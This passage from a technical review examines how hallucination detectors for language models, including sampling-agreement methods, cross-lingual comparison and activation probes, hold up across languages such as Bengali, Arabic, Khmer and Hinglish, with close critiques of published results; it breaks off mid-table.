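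The simplest version of SelfCheckGPT only counts words. It needs no model of meaning, but the text must first be split into words, which is difficult in Thai and Japanese because neither puts spaces between them. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much word splitting can affect a detector, although its own detector doesn't use repeated samples. That detector looks for the two neighbouring words with the lowest token probabilities. It splits text at spaces, so 229 of the paper's 443 Japanese answers counted as a single word. A Japanese word-splitting tool raised the AUROC from 67 to 71 with one scoring model and from 71 to 74 with another, but a similar tool for Thai lowered it from 68 to 55 and from 70 to 56.

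### One name in three spellings

Suppose a model answers a Bengali question ten times and means Kingstown every time, but spells the name in three ways: six times in the first, three times in the second and once in the third. If the grouping tool takes these for three different towns, the entropy, using the share of samples in each group as its probability, is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

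A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. If the tool groups the three spellings as one town, the entropy is 0. If it counts them as three towns, the entropy is 0.90 nats, the same as for three towns that really are different and appear in these proportions, so the detector can't distinguish a firm answer from a guess. A tool can also make the opposite mistake and group three different towns as one, which lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.

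Counting words has the same problem. For a one-word answer, the SelfCheckGPT score that Datta and colleagues used is roughly one minus the share of samples containing that word. The score is 0.4 if the original answer uses the most common spelling and 0.9 if it uses the rarest.

Spelling mostly affects the scores of Bengali answers with foreign names, which a Bengali writer can transliterate in several ways. True answers containing such names would then rank above false answers containing familiar ones, and the AUROC would fall. A new threshold would correct a uniform rise in scores, but not this change in ranking. Judging by the AUROC alone, the samples would seem to lack the signal, when the grouping tool had lost it.

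Spelling can also make a detector look better than it is. The labelling rule of Datta and colleagues marked some true answers as wrong because of unusual spellings. If the grouping tool also treats those spellings as different meanings, the same answers get a high entropy, and the AUROC rises as if the detector had caught real errors. Checking the groups by hand in each language, as Kuhn and colleagues did in English, would show how often this happens.

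### The same wrong answer every time

Now suppose all ten samples give the same wrong town in the same spelling. The entropy and the SelfCheckGPT score are both 0, just as they would be if all ten gave the correct town. Better grouping can't help, because the answers already agree. Qiao and colleagues point out that agreement measures how stable the answers are rather than whether they are correct.

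A model could easily behave like this in a language it handles badly. For instance, it might name the largest city in the region whenever it fails to recognize a county. Sampling with too little randomness has a similar effect, because the model then repeats its most likely answer even when that answer has a fairly low probability.

Detectors that use token probabilities also miss confident errors. Qiao and colleagues tested several on English answers from RAGTruth, setting the threshold so that each flagged 10% of the true answers. The best detector caught 9% of the false answers that the model had produced with high confidence, about as many as random flagging would.

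### Mu-SHROOM: marking the false words in 14 languages

Mu-SHROOM was a 2025 competition at SemEval, an annual workshop where research teams test their systems on shared tasks. Participants had to mark the hallucinated parts of answers in ten European languages and in Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Hindi. The answers came from 38 language models, and each language's test set contained between about 100 and 154 answers. Some of the languages, such as Basque, are small, but none is as poorly resourced as Amharic.

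Human annotators marked the characters they considered hallucinated in each answer. The share of annotators who marked a character became its probability of being hallucinated, and a majority vote gave a yes-or-no label. Annotators often disagreed. *Ask a Local* (2025) gives the example of an English question asking what Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for. The model's answer misspelled her surname, mentioned a silver medal, and said where she won rather than what she won for. An annotator could reasonably mark the surname, the word "silver" or the whole answer.

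The competition used two measures. The first, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of characters marked by both the system and the annotators, divided by the number marked by either. If the annotators mark 10 characters, the system marks 15, and 8 of these overlap, the IoU is 8/17, or 0.47. When an answer contains nothing false, a system scores 1 for marking nothing and 0 otherwise. The second is the correlation between the system's probabilities and the annotators', which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an uninformative system.

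IoU scores are hard to compare between languages. A system that marks every character gets an IoU equal to the average share of the text that annotators marked, which is 0.54 in Swedish but 0.19 in Spanish. A score of 0.45 would therefore be poor in Swedish but good in Spanish.

The most successful systems did not rely on sampling. The system in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) came first in Arabic and Basque and second in German, Swedish and Finnish. It used one language model to find suspicious passages and three others to vote on them. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) adapts SelfCheckGPT because the original can miss errors that a model makes consistently. The best version retrieves text from the web and asks GPT-4o five times which words of the answer are false, so it repeats the check rather than the answer. The paper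 reports an average IoU of 0.53 and an average correlation of 0.57 across the 14 languages.

*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025) stayed closer to the original idea and ranked 18th on average among more than 40 submissions. It generated 20 new answers to each question, cut the tested answer into short overlapping pieces, and looked for similar pieces in the new answers. The table compares its results with those of marking everything. The last column gives the results for a classifier from *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025), which was trained on about 64,000 answers labelled by GPT-4o and later tested on the Mu-SHROOM answers.

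| Language | Marking everything: IoU | Sampling: IoU | Sampling: correlation | Trained classifier: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Basque | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Catalan | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Czech | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| English | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Farsi | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
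| Finnish | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| French | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Hindi | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Italian | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Swedish | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The sampling system's average IoU is 0.37, compared with 0.34 for marking everything. The system does worse than marking everything in Finnish, Swedish and Chinese, and perhaps in English, where the paper gives its IoU as 0.347 in the text but 0.366 in the table. The correlations are more encouraging, as they are well above zero in every language.

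The correlation for Vemula and Krishnamurthy's method ranges from 0.16 in Chinese to 0.39 in Italian, although they write that it works equally well in a variety of languages. English shows no sign of an advantage, since its correlation of 0.21 is well below those for Hindi, Basque and Farsi. The test questions differ between languages, though, which may account for some of this variation.

The system is also a weak test of repeated sampling. The new answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rather than the various models that wrote the original answers, so they mainly show what this small model is unsure about. It sampled with very little randomness, at a temperature of 0.1, where 1 would leave the model's probabilities unchanged. The scoring formula may also be flawed. As written in the paper, one part of the score grows with the number of matching pieces even when they are identical.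 Twenty identical matches would give this part a value of ln 20, or about 3.0. Multiplied by its weight of 0.4, that is 1.2, above the researchers' thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7. Perfect agreement would then count as a hallucination, unless their code removes duplicates or rescales the score.

The trained classifier does much better, with an average IoU of 0.57, but even it scores below marking everything in Chinese and Swedish.

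Rykov and colleagues also tested three detectors based on token probabilities, on a separate set of answers in the same 14 languages. They set the threshold for each language on validation data. In English, Finnish, Hindi and Czech, all three detectors have the same IoU to two decimal places (45.69% in English, for example). Different scores are unlikely to produce identical markings by chance, so the best available threshold in these languages probably marked everything, in which case the detectors added nothing to the IoU.

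Mu-SHROOM is even less suitable for measuring how well a detector ranks whole answers, because almost every answer contains an error. Qiao and colleagues counted only 5 hallucination-free answers in the English test set, 4 in German, 3 in Chinese and 7 in Arabic. With only three in Chinese, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 33 points. One detector they tested, which uses the lowest token probability in the answer, had an AUROC in Chinese of 49 with probabilities from Qwen2.5 and 79 with probabilities from Gemma 2. A single answer could account for the whole difference.

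The competition's results can be used to work out the number of hallucination-free answers in the other languages. A baseline that marks nothing scores 1 on each such answer and 0 on all others, so its average IoU equals the share of hallucination-free answers in the test set. In English it is 0.0325, or 5 out of 154, which matches the count by Qiao and colleagues. In Farsi, Finnish, French, Hindi and Italian it is exactly 0, so these test sets contain no hallucination-free answers and can't be used to calculate an AUROC for whole answers.

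### Asking the question in a second language

A detector could also compare answers across languages. The larger Llama model named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English but named a different place in Hindi. Since the county has only one capital, at least one of the answers must be wrong. This comparison would reveal the error even if the model gave the same wrong town every time in Hindi.

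Agreement is harder to interpret because a model can make the same mistake in both languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore separates pairs of answers by whether both are correct, only one is correct or neither is. In a constructed example, a model answers 100 questions in both English and Swahili and gets 80 right in English and 50 right in Swahili.

| Constructed case | Questions | Answers agree |
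|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 45 | 45 |
| Only English correct | 35 | 0 |
| Only Swahili correct | 5 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 6 |

If the detector flags every disagreement, it catches 44 of the 50 false Swahili answers and wrongly flags only 5 of the 50 true ones. In English, it catches 14 of the 20 false answers but wrongly flags 35 of the 80 true ones. The comparison is therefore much more useful for checking answers in Swahili, the weaker language, but how useful depends on how often the model makes the same mistake in both languages. If the two answers agreed in all 15 cases where both are wrong, the detector would catch only 35 of the 50 false Swahili answers, and a quarter of the Swahili answers it left unflagged would be false.

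Comparing answers across languages may add little to repeated sampling in one language. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) collected ten responses to each question and measured the model's confidence by how often its most common answer appeared. The more confident the model was in the first language, the more often its most common answer matched the one in the second. When it was confident in both, its accuracy was nearly the same in each. If confident answers rarely conflict, comparing languages will seldom expose the errors that a model repeats consistently, which are the ones the comparison would be most useful for catching.

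Agreement across languages seems to contain some information about correctness, at least in mathematics. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 English problems that the models had translated into other languages. They gave the models no correct answers and rewarded a model when its answer matched the answers it gave across all the languages. The 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 55% to 77%, and its accuracy in Swahili rose from 40% to 50%. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on average, but its accuracy in Swahili fell from 20% to 18%. Some of the gains may come from greater consistency within each language, which the reward also encourages. The researchers used agreement to train the models, not to flag individual answers, so the results do not show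 what AUROC agreement would achieve as a detector.

Numbers are easy to compare in any language, so comparing numerical answers to mathematics questions doesn't require judging their meaning. The same is true of the years that *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* extracted from some of its answers. But comparing an English place name with an Amharic one requires a tool that can match names across scripts.

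Local knowledge creates a different difficulty, because the English answer may be the wrong one. *CALM* (2025) takes the most common answer across several languages as its best guess, while acknowledging that it may not be correct. If the model has learned a local fact only from Swahili text, this method can choose a wrong answer shared by the other languages over the correct Swahili one. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) asks each cultural question several times in English and in a local language, and trusts the language whose answers are more similar to each other. This allows it to choose the local-language answer over the English one, but it can also favor a language in which the model keeps repeating the same mistake. And if the embedding model used to compare answers gives all Swahili sentences similar embeddings, the Swahili answers will look consistent whatever they mean.

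Answers in two languages can differ and both be right. If someone asks for the emergency telephone number without naming a country, a model may reasonably assume one country in English and another in Swahili. A detector would flag the disagreement, although neither answer is a hallucination. The detector can't avoid this by assigning one country to each language. *Ask a Local*, which compares models specialized in different languages, acknowledges that many languages are spoken in several countries and that many countries have several official languages.

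## Why the same kind of probe transfers in one model and not in another

A probe has to work in the language of the answer, though it doesn't have to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. On short factual questions, Datta and colleagues found that probes trained in English lost most of their signal in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Two other studies suggest that these losses can be avoided in some models. In one, a probe trained on English answers from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini did as well on that model's Arabic answers as a probe trained on Arabic. With SILMA, a model optimized for Arabic, the English-trained probe did worse than guessing on Arabic answers. In the other study, a simple transformation of the activations closed nearly all of the gap between languages.

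### Six models in English and Arabic

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested whether a detector trained on a model's English answers also works on its Arabic answers, and the reverse. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o translated them into Arabic, and the researchers corrected the translations by hand and dropped the questions that lost their meaning. That left 772 questions in both languages, of which they kept 193 for testing.

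Six open models with up to 14 billion parameters answered the questions, and GPT-4o labeled each answer true or false by comparing it with a reference answer. "I don't know" counted as true because it contains no made-up claim. A bilingual annotator who could not see GPT-4o's labels agreed with 91% of them in a sample of 180 answers.

The detector uses how much the activations change between layers rather than the activations themselves. The researchers took every second layer and converted its activations into positive numbers that add up to 1. They compared each selected layer with the next selected one by cosine similarity and by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the total would have to move, and how far, to turn one list into the other. A model with 32 layers has 15 of these pairs and therefore 30 numbers, each averaged over all the tokens in the answer.

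The researchers made the same comparisons for the attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They also summarized the token probabilities with measures such as the model's lowest confidence at any step and the average jump in confidence from one token to the next. They fed all these features into a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. This network takes far fewer inputs than an ordinary probe, which takes thousands of activations.

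Arabic answers tend to have lower and more widely spread token probabilities than English ones, so a classifier trained on English would receive unusual inputs when tested on Arabic. For the cross-language tests, Alansari and colleagues therefore rescaled every feature separately in each language, replacing each value with its rank and mapping the ranks to a standard bell curve. A feature with a median of 0.9 in English and 0.7 in Arabic would then have a median of 0 in both. This method requires a collection of Arabic answers, but the answers don't need labels.

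The scores for transfer between languages thus already include a scaling adjustment. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), by contrast, keeps the scaling from the training data when it tests probes for unanswerable questions on a new subject, and it fits nothing to the test set. The additional experiments in *CrossHallu* vary the features but not the scaling, so they do not show how well an English probe would do on Arabic without the adjustment.

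The next table gives the AUROC of each model's detector. The share of signal kept is the transferred probe's AUROC minus 50, divided by the AUROC minus 50 of a probe trained in the test language.

| Model | English probe on Arabic | Arabic probe on Arabic | Signal kept | Arabic probe on English | English probe on English | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 78.0 | 77.6 | all | 66.0 | 67.3 | 93% |
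| Aya | 73.4 | 76.0 | 90% | 57.3 | 82.9 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 81% | 59.7 | 69.8 | 49% |
| Ministral | 63.4 | 79.4 | 46% | 66.4 | 71.5 | 76% |
| ALLaM | 50.7 | 64.7 | 5% | 57.3 | 69.9 | 37% |
| SILMA | 43.3 | 78.9 | none | 43.9 | 70.0 | none |

Alansari and colleagues write that performance drops in all six models, but Phi-4-mini's English probe scores half a point higher on Arabic answers than its Arabic probe does. That difference is too small to mean anything, so the English probe appears to transfer to Arabic with no measurable loss.

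Small differences in the table generally deserve little weight. Several detectors for Phi-4-mini have exactly the F1 score they would get by flagging every Arabic answer if 148 of the 193 were false, which would leave only 45 true answers. With so few, an AUROC of 78 has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of questions alone. The paper's margins are smaller because they cover only the variation between six training runs. The gaps for Ministral, ALLaM and SILMA are much too large to be explained by this sampling error.

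### A score below 50

SILMA's English probe averages 43.3 on Arabic answers, which means it tends to rank true answers as more suspect than false ones. Scores differ by about 5 points between training runs, so this average is weak evidence of a reversal. The results for the separate groups of features are much clearer.

| Features used | SILMA: English probe on Arabic | SILMA: Arabic probe on Arabic | ALLaM: English probe on Arabic | ALLaM: Arabic probe on Arabic |
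|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in activations | 32.4 | 75.8 | 56.5 | 61.7 |
| Changes in attention | 70.7 | 76.9 | 47.4 | 51.5 |
| Token probabilities | 65.2 | 71.7 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| Attention and token probabilities | 75.3 | 79.3 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| All features | 43.3 | 78.9 | 50.7 | 64.7 |

SILMA's English probe scores 32.4 on Arabic when it uses only the changes in activations between layers. Inverting its scores would raise the result to 67.6. This reversal could happen if, for example, activations changed more between two layers for false answers than for true ones in English, but less in Arabic. Rescaling each language separately cannot correct the reversal because it keeps the values in the same order.

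Reversals also occur within English. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on layers 4 to 10, trained on simple statements, had an AUROC near 0 on statements containing "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of statement.

The other features in SILMA transfer well. Without the changes in activations, the English probe scores 75.3 on Arabic, which is 86% of the signal that an Arabic probe finds in the same features. SILMA looks worst in the first table because the reversed features mask a signal that is usable in both languages. A developer with labels only in English would have had no warning, since the changes in activations work fairly well in English, scoring 67.9.

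Leaving those features out does not help in general. Averaged over all models and both directions, the detector scores 3.2 points higher without them, but the entire gain comes from SILMA, and the other five models do slightly worse on average. Alansari and colleagues conclude that changes in activations are the most informative and transferable features. From English to Arabic, however, the detector averages 64 over the six models with attention features alone and 58 with changes in activations alone.

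The explanation is different for ALLaM, a bilingual model from Saudi Arabia. A probe on its attention features scores 51.5 even when trained on Arabic, so those features contain hardly any signal for a probe to detect. The English probe's score of 47.4 therefore doesn't show whether it transfers.

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes to recognize grammatical sentences in 17 languages, using a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. Transfer was worse between more distant languages, but in Arabic, Hindi, Urdu and Turkish the probes did no better than guessing even in their own language. Without those four languages, distance explained only half as much of the variation in transfer. Part of the apparent effect of distance may therefore have come from probes that had never worked, although dropping the four languages also narrowed the range of distances.

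ALLaM's probes transfer poorly within Arabic too. Alansari and colleagues also trained detectors on HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions on subjects such as religion and Arab culture. ALLaM's HalluScore probe scored 44.4 on the Arabic TruthfulQA answers, compared with 50.7 for the English probe, so changing the questions hurt performance at least as much as changing the language.

### Does overlap between the languages explain the difference?

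Alansari and colleagues attribute good transfer to two conditions: the features must separate true answers from false ones within each language, and the two languages must overlap in feature space. They support this with t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional points in two dimensions and are meant to keep close neighbors together. English and Arabic answers mix more in the plots for Phi-4-mini and Aya than in those for ALLaM and SILMA. The researchers suggest that balanced multilingual training causes the mixing and that optimizing a model for Arabic keeps the languages further apart.

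The table doesn't fit this explanation well. Overlap between Aya's English and Arabic answers would be mutual, yet its probe keeps 90% of the signal from English to Arabic and only 22% from Arabic to English. The paper also describes English and Arabic as following almost the same path through Ministral's layers, but that model's English probe loses more than half of its signal in Arabic.

Overlap between two languages can't guarantee that a probe will transfer, because overlap doesn't depend on which answers are true. If true and false answers swapped places between English and Arabic, the two languages could overlap perfectly while a probe trained on English misclassified every Arabic answer.

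*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between similarity and alignment. Two languages are similar if the same sentences are close neighbors in both. They are aligned if the model also encodes the shared information along the same directions. A probe trained in one language can work in the other without adjustment only if the two are aligned. In experiments with small models trained on artificial languages, alignment appeared when enough of the training sentences mixed the two languages. Whether a probe transfers between English and Arabic may therefore depend more on how often the two languages occur together in the model's training text than on how much Arabic the text contains, though nobody has tested this for hallucination probes.

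Overlap does seem to help predict other kinds of transfer. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, trained 21 models on tasks in English, such as reading comprehension, and tested them in up to nine other languages. They compared the results with four measures of how much the languages share. The best predictor, how often a token's nearest neighbors came from other languages, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer (1 would be a perfect match). The relationship held within model families and after adjusting for model size. CKA, a common measure of overall geometric similarity, had a correlation of only 0.14.

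The same study gives a reason to distrust two-dimensional plots. One of its measures first reduces the activations to their dominant directions, which in several models left only two. The languages looked fully mixed in those two dimensions, but a classifier could still identify the language with 96 to 99% accuracy from the discarded directions. t-SNE reduces the data differently, so its plots may not have this flaw. Still, counting neighbors in the full set of features would test the overlap explanation better than a plot, though even that test would be weak with only six models.

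### Probes that read the question

In the second study, *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe can detect a problematic question before the model answers it. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each question, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

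They built three datasets, with translations or questions that linguists checked:

| Dataset | What the probe must distinguish | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQAParallel | Questions with true and false premises | English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer, Lao |
| SeaRefuse | Questions about real and invented people, places or works | English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese |
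| TrueFalseMultiLang | True and false statements | English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian, Thai |

For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, and "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" has a true one. The label depends on the question, not on how the model answers it. A probe could therefore score perfectly without detecting any hallucinations about reasonable questions, such as what the capital of Irion County is. It might also learn to recognize wording typical of each kind of question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* found that simple word counts could largely separate the two kinds in some English datasets of this type.

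Xiao and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC. In FreshQAParallel, every question has a counterpart with the opposite kind of premise, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, transfer between languages is worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. At layer 19, the English probe is right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer. Some of the 10-point gap may reflect a weaker signal in Khmer, which even a probe trained on Khmer would not recover. Probes trained on Khmer do about as well in the other languages as in Khmer.

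In both model families, transfer peaks in the middle or upper-middle layers and gets worse toward the end. Doshi and colleagues suggest this happens because the early layers process the words of a particular language, the middle layers represent content that languages share, and the last layers prepare the next word in a particular language. Datta and colleagues trained their probes on the last layer, which may partly explain why those probes transferred so poorly.

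Transfer also depends on which tokens the activations come from. Averaging the activations over the whole question, instead of using the last token, lowers accuracy across languages from 84.0% to 79.5%, but lowers accuracy within a language by less than 1 point.

### Moving the activations before applying the probe

Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting the activations so that an existing probe could work in a new language. Neither changes the model or the probe. The first, mean shifting, moves all the activations by the same amount:

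x′ = x + (μ_source − μ_target)

Here x is the list of activations for a question in the new language, μ_target is the average list in that language, and μ_source is the average in the language of the probe. The second method, linear projection, multiplies the activations by a matrix W:

x′ = xW, where W minimizes ‖X_source − X_target W‖²

Each row of X_source holds the activations for one question in the probe's language, and the same row of X_target holds the activations for its translation. The method chooses the W that, when applied to X_target, minimizes the sum of squared differences from X_source.

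The toy example from Ahmad and colleagues shows how the methods differ. The first number separates true from false claims in English, the second does so in Arabic, and the third is always 0, so it is left out here. The true Arabic claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and the false ones are at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The Arabic average is (5, 5) and the English average is (0, 0), so mean shifting subtracts 5 from each number. This moves the true claims to (−1, 2) and (1, 2) and the false ones to (−1, −2) and (1, −2). The first number still doesn't separate true from false claims, so the English probe fails. A matrix that then swaps the two numbers moves the true claims to (2, −1) and (2, 1), where they are in English, and the English probe works.

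For a linear probe with weights w, this is a general result. After mean shifting, the probe's weighted sum is

w·x′ = w·x + w·(μ_source − μ_target)

Mean shifting adds the same constant to every question's score, so it leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. It can improve accuracy only by correcting the threshold. Linear projection can change the ranking because w·(xW) equals x·(Ww), which means the probe scores x along a new direction, Ww.

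This helps interpret the average accuracy across English, Thai and Chinese:

| Layer | No adjustment | Mean shifting with translated questions | Mean shifting with unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

At layer 4, a probe trained on another language looks almost useless without adjustment. A constant shift raises its accuracy to 76%, so its ranking must already have been informative, and most of the failure came from a misplaced threshold. At layers 17 and 18, the natural choices in practice, the shift adds about 1 point or less. For these three languages, choosing a good layer improves accuracy far more than mean shifting does.

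The averages can come from different questions in each language instead of translations. In the last column, about 7,000 such questions per language worked nearly as well as about 480 translated pairs. Mean shifting is therefore easy to apply even to languages with few translated texts, as long as some questions are available.

Across all eight languages, mean shifting still leaves a gap between transferred probes and probes trained in the test language. Linear projection nearly closes it, which suggests that the remaining difference is partly a difference in direction. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a Malay probe reaches 88.2% on Khmer and a Thai probe reaches 86.6% on Lao, and both beat the probe trained in the test language. These are the highest scores from many combinations of layers and source languages, so they are probably a little optimistic.

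The translated questions used to fit the projection W in this experiment already have labels, because a question with a false premise in English still has one in Khmer. Anyone who has those questions could train a Khmer probe directly. The projection saves labelling only if W is fitted on ordinary translated text. Xiao and colleagues propose computing such matrices in advance from larger collections of translations.

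Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, provide some evidence that this could work. They took language models trained separately, each on a single language, and used translated sentences to fit a rotation from one model's activations to another's. When they inserted rotated activations from an English model into a German one that was completing a sentence about a capital city, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer, so the rotation had carried over factual content. More flexible transformations matched the activations more closely but were worse at finding the right translation, so a simple map may also be the safer choice for a probe. Most of these models were small, with at most about 1 billion parameters.

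### Training the model on translated questions

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models themselves to translate questions between two languages. The training data included no answers and no labels showing which questions were unanswerable. After training on Khmer and English, average probe accuracy on FreshQAParallel rose by 2.3%, to 88%, in the best layer of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy in Llama's upper layers rose by more than 10% after training on Khmer and Thai or on Lao and English, but probes on those layers had transferred poorly before the training.

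On SeaRefuse, the same Qwen training helped mainly in Chinese, where accuracy rose from 93.6% to 95.9%. English, Indonesian and Thai gained less than half a percentage point each, and Vietnamese lost a quarter of a point. The researchers suggest that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safeguards in the model's strongest language, but they did not test this mechanism. The gains are also small compared with the effect of choosing a better layer.

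Even when a probe correctly flags a false premise, the model may still answer badly. Xiao and colleagues asked the models questions with false premises and added a hint that the premise might be false, as a system could do after a probe flagged the question. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate rose from 20% to 44% in Vietnamese, but only from 8% to 12% in Khmer and from 1% to 2% in Lao. In Khmer and Lao, a system would do better to withhold the answer than to ask the model to try again.

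### Aligning answers instead of questions

Alansari and colleagues rescaled one feature at a time, which corrects differences in level and spread but can't exchange one feature for another or undo a reversal. The linear projection used by Xiao and colleagues can do both, because it combines all the activations and uses translations to match combinations in one language to those in the other. It might therefore have repaired SILMA's reversed features, but Alansari and colleagues did not try it, and Xiao and colleagues did not test the models that failed in Arabic.

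The method is also harder to apply to answers than to questions, because a model may respond to a question and its translation with answers that differ in meaning, as with the capital of Irion County in English and Hindi. Fitting W on such pairs would map the activations of a false Hindi answer onto those of a true English one, and the English probe would then miss the error. Researchers could avoid this by fitting W on the model's activations for the same written statements in both languages, then applying it to the model's own answers. Neither study tested such a map.

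## Near-perfect scores on mixed Hindi-English and translated text

Two studies from 2026 report high scores in other languages without adjusting the activations. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) trained probes on English or Hindi answers and tested them on Hinglish, the mix of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type to chatbots. The AUROC ranged from 87.6 to 99.1. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports up to 96.2 in French, 89.1 in Bangla (Bengali) and 78.5 in Amharic. By contrast, the English-trained probes of Datta and colleagues scored 54 on Hindi questions about capitals. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two newer studies obtained and labelled their answers.

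### Hindi with English words mixed in

Singh used 2,242 Hindi and 1,190 English questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. A hallucination is an answer that the passage does not support. A program then made a Hinglish version of each Hindi passage and question by replacing about 40% of the content words with English words from a bilingual dictionary and leaving the grammatical words unchanged. *Is zile ki rajdhani kya hai?* ("what is the capital of this district?") might become *is district ki capital kya hai?* This brought the total to 5,674 questions.

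Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered all of them. Singh trained linear probes at every layer, on either the last token of the prompt (before the model has written anything) or the last token of the answer. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Model and position | English probe on English | English probe on Hinglish | Hindi probe on Hinglish | Hinglish probe on Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
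| Llama, end of prompt | 76.9 | 89.8 | 95.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, end of answer | 81.1 | 92.4 | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| Mistral, end of prompt | 75.5 | 91.7 | 93.9 | 89.3 |
| Mistral, end of answer | 89.4 | 93.9 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| Qwen, end of prompt | 77.1 | 87.6 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Qwen, end of answer | 83.7 | 93.4 | 96.4 | 98.1 |

Hindi-trained probes beat English-trained ones on Hinglish in all six comparisons. Singh suggests that they benefit from the grammar and script that Hindi and this kind of Hinglish share. But every Hinglish question is a rewritten version of a question the Hindi probe saw in training. A probe that had memorized which questions the model gets right would also do well on the rewritten versions. That might be why the Hindi probes beat even the Hinglish probes, which were tested on questions they had not seen, in four of the six rows.

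In every row, the probes trained on English rank Hinglish answers more accurately than English ones, by 4.5 to 16 points. A detector should not normally improve outside its training language, so the Hinglish answers labelled true and false probably differ in some way that is unusually easy to detect.

### Seventeen true answers

The models' results suggest where to look. This is the share of answers that Singh's rule labelled faithful, meaning supported by the passage:

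| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

For Mistral, that leaves 17 faithful answers out of 2,242 in Hindi and at most 22 in Hinglish. With 22 faithful answers, moving one from one end of the ranking to the other changes the AUROC by 4.5 points, which is more than the 2.2-point gap between Mistral's English and Hindi probes at the end of the prompt. Singh also trained a small neural network on the same Hinglish activations, and it scored 69.9, compared with 89.3 for the linear probe.

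Having few true answers makes the AUROC noisier but doesn't raise it on average, because random scores still give an average AUROC of 50. Choosing the best of 33 sets of activations then favours those that scored high by chance. Mistral's best Hindi probe at the end of the prompt uses activations from layer 2, after very little processing. Xiao and colleagues found that probes for false premises transferred worst in the early layers.

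Singh acknowledges that the imbalance makes the scores noisier and perhaps too optimistic, but doubts that it explains the whole pattern, which appears in three models and at two positions. The Llama results support this, since Llama has about 540 faithful answers in Hindi, enough for a fairly stable AUROC, and its Hindi probe still reaches 96.3 on Hinglish. However, all three models answered the same questions, and the same rule was used to label their answers, so their agreement can't rule out a problem with the labels.

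### Wrong answers or wrong labels?

The rule compares the words of the answer with those of a reference answer. If the answer has *n* words, the reference has *g* and they share *s*, the overlap score is

F1 = 2s ÷ (n + g)

and an answer counts as faithful if F1 is at least 0.5. The following cases are constructed.

| Reference | Model's answer | F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
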